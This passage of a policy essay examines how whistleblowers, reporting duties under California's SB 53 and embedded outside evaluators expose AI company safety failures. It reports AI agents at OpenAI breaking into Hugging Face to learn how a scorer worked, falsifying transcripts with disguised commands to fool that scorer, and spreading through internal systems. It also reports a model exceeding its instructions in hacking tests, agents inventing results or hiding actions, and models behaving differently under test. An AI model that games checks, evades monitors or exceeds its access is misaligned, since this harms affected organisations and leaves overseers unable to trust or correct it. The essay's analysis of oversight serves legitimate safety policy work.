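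| Warnings about monitoring, before July 2026 | Poor monitoring of OpenAI's tests | Partly, OpenAI admitted the gap | Not known |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None | Does not apply | None known |
| German wiki, September 2026 | Officials knew weeks before disclosure | Partly, from web traffic | None known |
| October 2026 dismissals | None | Does not apply | Three jobs, cause disputed |
| Axios report, November 2026 | None tied to a named model or test | Mostly not | None known |

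By this count, insiders revealed six specific failures in about two and a half years, and the companies fully confirmed two of them. Other counts could be reasonable. For example, the wiki sources added to a story that outside researchers had already found, and some people might call Meta's rules a bad policy rather than a safety failure. The table covers only prominent episodes, and AIWI's count of 16 anonymous disclosures in about a year suggests there were others.

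Of the six, only the GPT-4 tests were disclosed by a person who gave his name. The warnings about monitoring came from employees whose names never became public, and the rest came from sources whom journalists did not identify. The people who openly gave up or risked the most revealed little about particular failures. The best-known whistleblowers are therefore a poor guide to what insiders have contributed, since much of what they are known for is a warning or an employment dispute.

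Defenders of the whistleblowers reply that confidentiality agreements and fear keep insiders from disclosing specifics. An employee who may share opinions but not inside information will naturally give a general warning. Precise details can also identify the source.

The events of 2026 support this reply. When 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, some of their colleagues probably already knew about the German wiki, because visitors from OpenAI's network had viewed it in June. The public heard the employees' general warning more than five weeks before it heard about the wiki. Kokotajlo's allegation about GPT-4 also seemed weakly supported until Microsoft admitted it was true.

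The reply can't show that any particular warning is correct, though. A warning without details could come from an employee who knows of a serious failure or from one who is only worried, since both may have to speak in general terms. Insiders may also have given California's attorney general details that they withheld from journalists.

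## Whether each route strengthens the other and what outside inspection adds

A reporting duty can give insiders something they can safely disclose. If a company is required to report a failure and doesn't, that is a violation, and any employee in California can safely disclose it to a government agency even if the failure was not catastrophic.

Insiders strengthen the reporting duty in return, because they make concealed failures more likely to be discovered. The invented company would lose $20 million by reporting a failure, or $100 million if it were caught concealing one. When it estimates a 10% chance of discovery, its expected loss from concealment is $10 million, so it stays silent. If insiders raise that estimate to 30%, the expected loss rises to $30 million, so it reports.

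Whether insiders can raise the chance that far depends on how many of them know. Suppose outsiders alone have a 10% chance of discovering the failure, and each employee who knows about it has an independent 2% chance of speaking. With 13 such employees, the chance of discovery is

1 − 0.9 × 0.98^13 ≈ 31%

| Invented example | Chance of discovery | Expected cost of silence | What the company does |
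|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders only | 10% | $10 million | Conceals |
| Outsiders and 5 employees | 19% | $19 million | Conceals |
| Outsiders and 13 employees | 31% | $31 million | Reports |
| Outsiders and an inspection with a 15% chance of finding the failure | 24% | $24 million | Reports |

Research on corporate fraud implies that each employee has roughly a 0.4% chance of speaking up. At that rate, it takes 63 employees to reach a 30% chance that at least one will, so a failure that five people know about would probably stay hidden.

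When the threat of disclosure works, the company reports a failure because it expects that an insider otherwise would, so no insider has to speak. A count of disclosures therefore understates what insiders contribute, and employees who never contacted anyone may deserve some of the credit for a company's reports.

The reporting duty protects insiders less when it covers few kinds of incidents. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the agents' takeover of the German wiki, so an OpenAI employee who disclosed it in June would not have been exposing a failure to report. To be protected, the employee would have needed to point to another violation, such as a breach of OpenAI's published safety framework. A duty that covered more kinds of incidents would therefore protect more employees as well as produce more reports.

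### What happened to company accounts

Company accounts offer a fair test of this argument, because the law requires them and researchers can later find out whether they were false. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*, studied complaints that employees of listed companies filed with the US Labor Department between 2003 and 2010, alleging retaliation for reporting suspected fraud. Compared with similar companies, those that faced a complaint became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years.

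The complaints may not have caused all of the improvement. Employees tend to complain when a company is at its worst, and some companies would have improved anyway. Others may have changed their managers or faced stricter auditors. The study also can't rule out that some companies became better at hiding misreporting, since it relies on cases that eventually came to light.

Berger and Lee (2022) studied rewards instead, in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* The SEC's reward programme began in 2011, but some companies already faced a similar threat. Several states paid people who exposed fraud against the state, which could include fraud against a state pension fund that owned a company's shares. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at companies where the threat was new, relative to those that already faced it.

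That effect is useful, but it would leave most fraud in place. If 10% of large companies commit fraud in an average year, as Dyck and colleagues estimated, a proportional fall of that size would leave about 8% or 9% still doing so. The true effect could be larger, because the comparison companies also came under the new programme and because rewards should help uncover more frauds. It could be smaller if something else in those years affected the two groups differently.

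Both studies measure whether companies misreported less. They don't show that companies became more willing to admit failures, since a company with less fraud also has less to admit. A regulator would welcome either change, but only a greater willingness to admit failures would reveal hidden ones.

A reporting duty also fails if an engineer's knowledge never reaches the people who file reports, so internal channels matter. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses nearly two million internal reports from a company that runs hotlines for more than 1,000 listed US companies. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use (roughly the gap between an average company and one with fairly heavy use) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

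Well-run companies may both encourage complaints and avoid lawsuits, so the hotline may not be the cause. Still, the result is evidence against treating a large number of internal complaints as a bad sign. A regulator that did so would give companies a reason to discourage complaints.

Accounting also provides strong evidence against expecting too much from the two routes together. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act combined a reporting duty with whistleblower protection and outside audits, yet only about a third of the companies that Rice and Weber studied reported their weaknesses in time. Having both routes in law is evidently not enough if the penalties are small and few people expect to be caught.

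### How the routes can weaken each other

A company that fears both regulators and its own staff may respond by making failures harder to know about. It can write less down, tell fewer people or keep its safety staff away from sensitive work. Keeping safety staff away would be a perverse result of SB 53, which gives its strongest protections to the people who assess and manage the gravest risks. The company most needs to inform these employees, but they are also the best placed to report its failures.

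There is little evidence that AI developers have hidden defects from their own workers. The models of managers doing so are theoretical, and OpenAI denies that it dismissed its three safety researchers for speaking out. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who saw them might reasonably decide to put less in writing.

Developers need the logs of agent runs to train and repair their models, so deleting them all would disrupt that work. It is much easier for an engineer not to write a note saying that a model's behaviour looks deceptive, yet that note may be the only proof that anyone understood the log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends specifying what information developers should keep and give to investigators on request. Such a rule would preserve the logs but couldn't recover judgements that engineers never wrote down.

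An employee who could earn millions by reporting to a regulator may skip the internal channel, which could have fixed the problem sooner. US law both encourages and discourages internal reporting. Under the SEC's rules, someone who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days is treated as having reported to the SEC on the date of the internal report. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have already reported to the SEC.

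Many insiders try their employer first even when outside reporting is rewarded, as most of the drug company employees interviewed by Kesselheim and colleagues had done. People who plan to stay at a company, or who like their colleagues, have reasons beyond money to give it a chance to fix the problem. The danger that rewards will lead staff to bypass the internal channel is probably greatest where they already distrust it, and reports made through such a channel may not have led to many fixes anyway.

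### Three researchers inside OpenAI

Some people conclude that both routes need outside inspection to support them. In the invented example, a 15% chance that an inspection finds the failure is enough to make the company report it, even if no employee would ever speak. Inspection can also find failures that nobody in the company has recognised. Its value depends on what the inspector is allowed to see and publish, which the companies have so far mostly decided themselves.

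OpenAI allowed an unusually detailed inspection after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, planned to spend two days in OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

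Their findings changed the public account of the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They had already worked out how to generate the required answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The scorer did not in fact check the transcripts for cheating.

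The researchers also found that some agents had falsified records by making a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained disguised commands. The ones the researchers noticed were small tests, and in every case they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people. The question under SB 53 is whether a model deceived its developer, and a company could argue that tricking its scoring software doesn't count.

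A one-page incident report would not have contained any of this, and a single engineer could hardly have worked it out alone. But under the terms, the researchers could not examine most questions about OpenAI's own conduct. The company set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the agents' continued spread through OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

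Within that period, OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. Six asked which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
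- how the behaviour arose in training
- how far the security breach went
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies worked.

The first exclusion soon looked important, because nine days after METR published on 26 August, a different group of researchers revealed the German wiki. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. The investigators had agreed not to ask which executives knew about the warning signs in May, so they could not have reported it.

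Even within its scope, the work depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The researchers pointed out gaps in the first sets of transcripts, and OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit. The researchers could not run the main model. They also had to rely on AI tools to read most of the material, and these tools missed some tampering, including some by the agent that had started the message board.

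METR also acknowledged that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

### The terms for embedded evaluators

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have employee-like access. The six evaluators have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic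 cannot veto what they publish. It can, however, require redactions.

OpenAI announced its programme a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had also promised "employee-like access", but the terms are narrower. Transluce, one of the four organisations taking part, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will have six weeks from early December to study selected tests of whether models deceive or manipulate. It will see at least one unreleased model but may publish results only about released ones.

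That restriction removes much of the public value, since the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the team that built the models will at least see them. It will also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research, another of the four, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

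NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee outside an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the German wiki, told NPR that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations.

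An employee may therefore have to tell the company about a concern with a model before discussing it with the inspector, so talking to the inspector is of little use to someone who fears retaliation. Still, Apollo could use a brief tip to find the evidence itself and publish it without quoting anyone.

METR's assignment at OpenAI may be the most revealing of the four. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and it can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz likens to contract work.

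| Inspection | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Six days, seven agreed questions, about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, October | One internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Employee-like access for six people | No veto, but Anthropic can redact |
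| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, approved staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions and must confirm what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, selected models and tests | Nothing on unreleased models, and OpenAI can ask for redactions |

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR conducted its October review under the older, weaker arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against human wishes. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that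 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. No reporting duty covers a weak monitor that has not yet missed anything serious, and no employee is known to have disclosed this weakness. The reviewers could not describe the examples, so the public learned of the problem without its details.

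In November, METR published two further assessments, based on much wider access, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research leaves less time to notice safety problems before the next model arrives. In its public August report, Anthropic had said the speed-up was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put the most likely figure just under two but said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

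METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July. But it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A speed-up of 1.97 is almost the same in practice as one of 2. Anthropic's public wording was not false, but it gave readers less reason for concern than the private version did.

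Readers can't check METR's judgement, however. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where they rested on redacted evidence, which is more than a company's own report normally offers.

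*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control. An accountant can certify accounts without publishing every invoice because other accountants would apply the same rules, but AI evaluators have no such rules. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

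### Proposals for verification

California does not require any of these inspections. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, but SB 53 left them out. Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028. A developer can therefore end its arrangement with an evaluator whenever the contract allows.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research organisation, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which gives advice on carrying out laws like SB 53. The paper proposes letting companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, but having them disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies would then verify the companies' claims about their risks and how well the practices work.

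They want California to increase the number of people able to evaluate frontier models and to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Much depends on early decisions, including how detailed a company's safety framework must be and how officials sort incident reports. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic make that concern less remote.

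The verification half of this approach is still mostly missing. SB 53 gives the state incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, but no inspectors to compare them with a developer's logs. It may also be hard to build that capacity without drawing on people from the industry. Since working on the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group has joined the California agency that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves will be common in a small field, and they make conflict-of-interest rules more important.

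*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, is more specific about inspections. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Evaluators should at minimum cover how a developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models' aims match the developer's. OpenAI's pilots touch on some of these subjects, but a six-week visit falls far short of continuous assessment.

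### Failures that only inspection would find

The clearest case comes from Anthropic, which found a missed break-in before the outside inspectors had begun to read. In August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR, the company noticed a set of test runs that its July search for break-ins had missed. These contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Nobody had known about it for some seven months, so until then the company could not have reported it and no employee could have disclosed it.

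Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic used its own model for the closer examination, and the July search had also seemed thorough.

Outside testers can also find failures on their own equipment. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had gone beyond its instructions in nine of 43 hacking tests and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms this. Because the institute held the evidence, it did not have to wait for the developer to recognise or admit the problem.

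Inspectors can also bring together many lesser incidents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by inventing results or hiding what they had done. Few if any would have met California's trigger, and an employee who saw just one might have thought it too minor to risk a job over. METR needed the companies' approval to publish any non-public information.

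Timing limits what a tester can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Models may also behave better when they detect a test. Inspectors therefore need records of unstaged behavior from training and internal use.

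Inspectors could also use such records to estimate how much a company leaves out. Suppose they choose which runs to search and find ten failures, four of which the company had already reported. That suggests the company reports 40% of its failures, although with only ten failures the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The inspectors could publish this estimate without revealing how any model works, so a company would find it hard to justify redacting it.

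A company can still withhold a great deal from inspectors it has invited. It can set the dates, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face investigation, agree to only some questions, or decline a request for more access. It may know of a failure in a part of its systems that the agreement does not mention. It can redact the evidence and leave only the conclusions, and it may never have kept the logs that inspectors need. Inspection is weakest on what executives knew and when, because the evidence is in messages and conversations that outside evaluators mostly don't see. To learn what executives knew, the public still depends on an employee who was present or an authority that can demand the messages.
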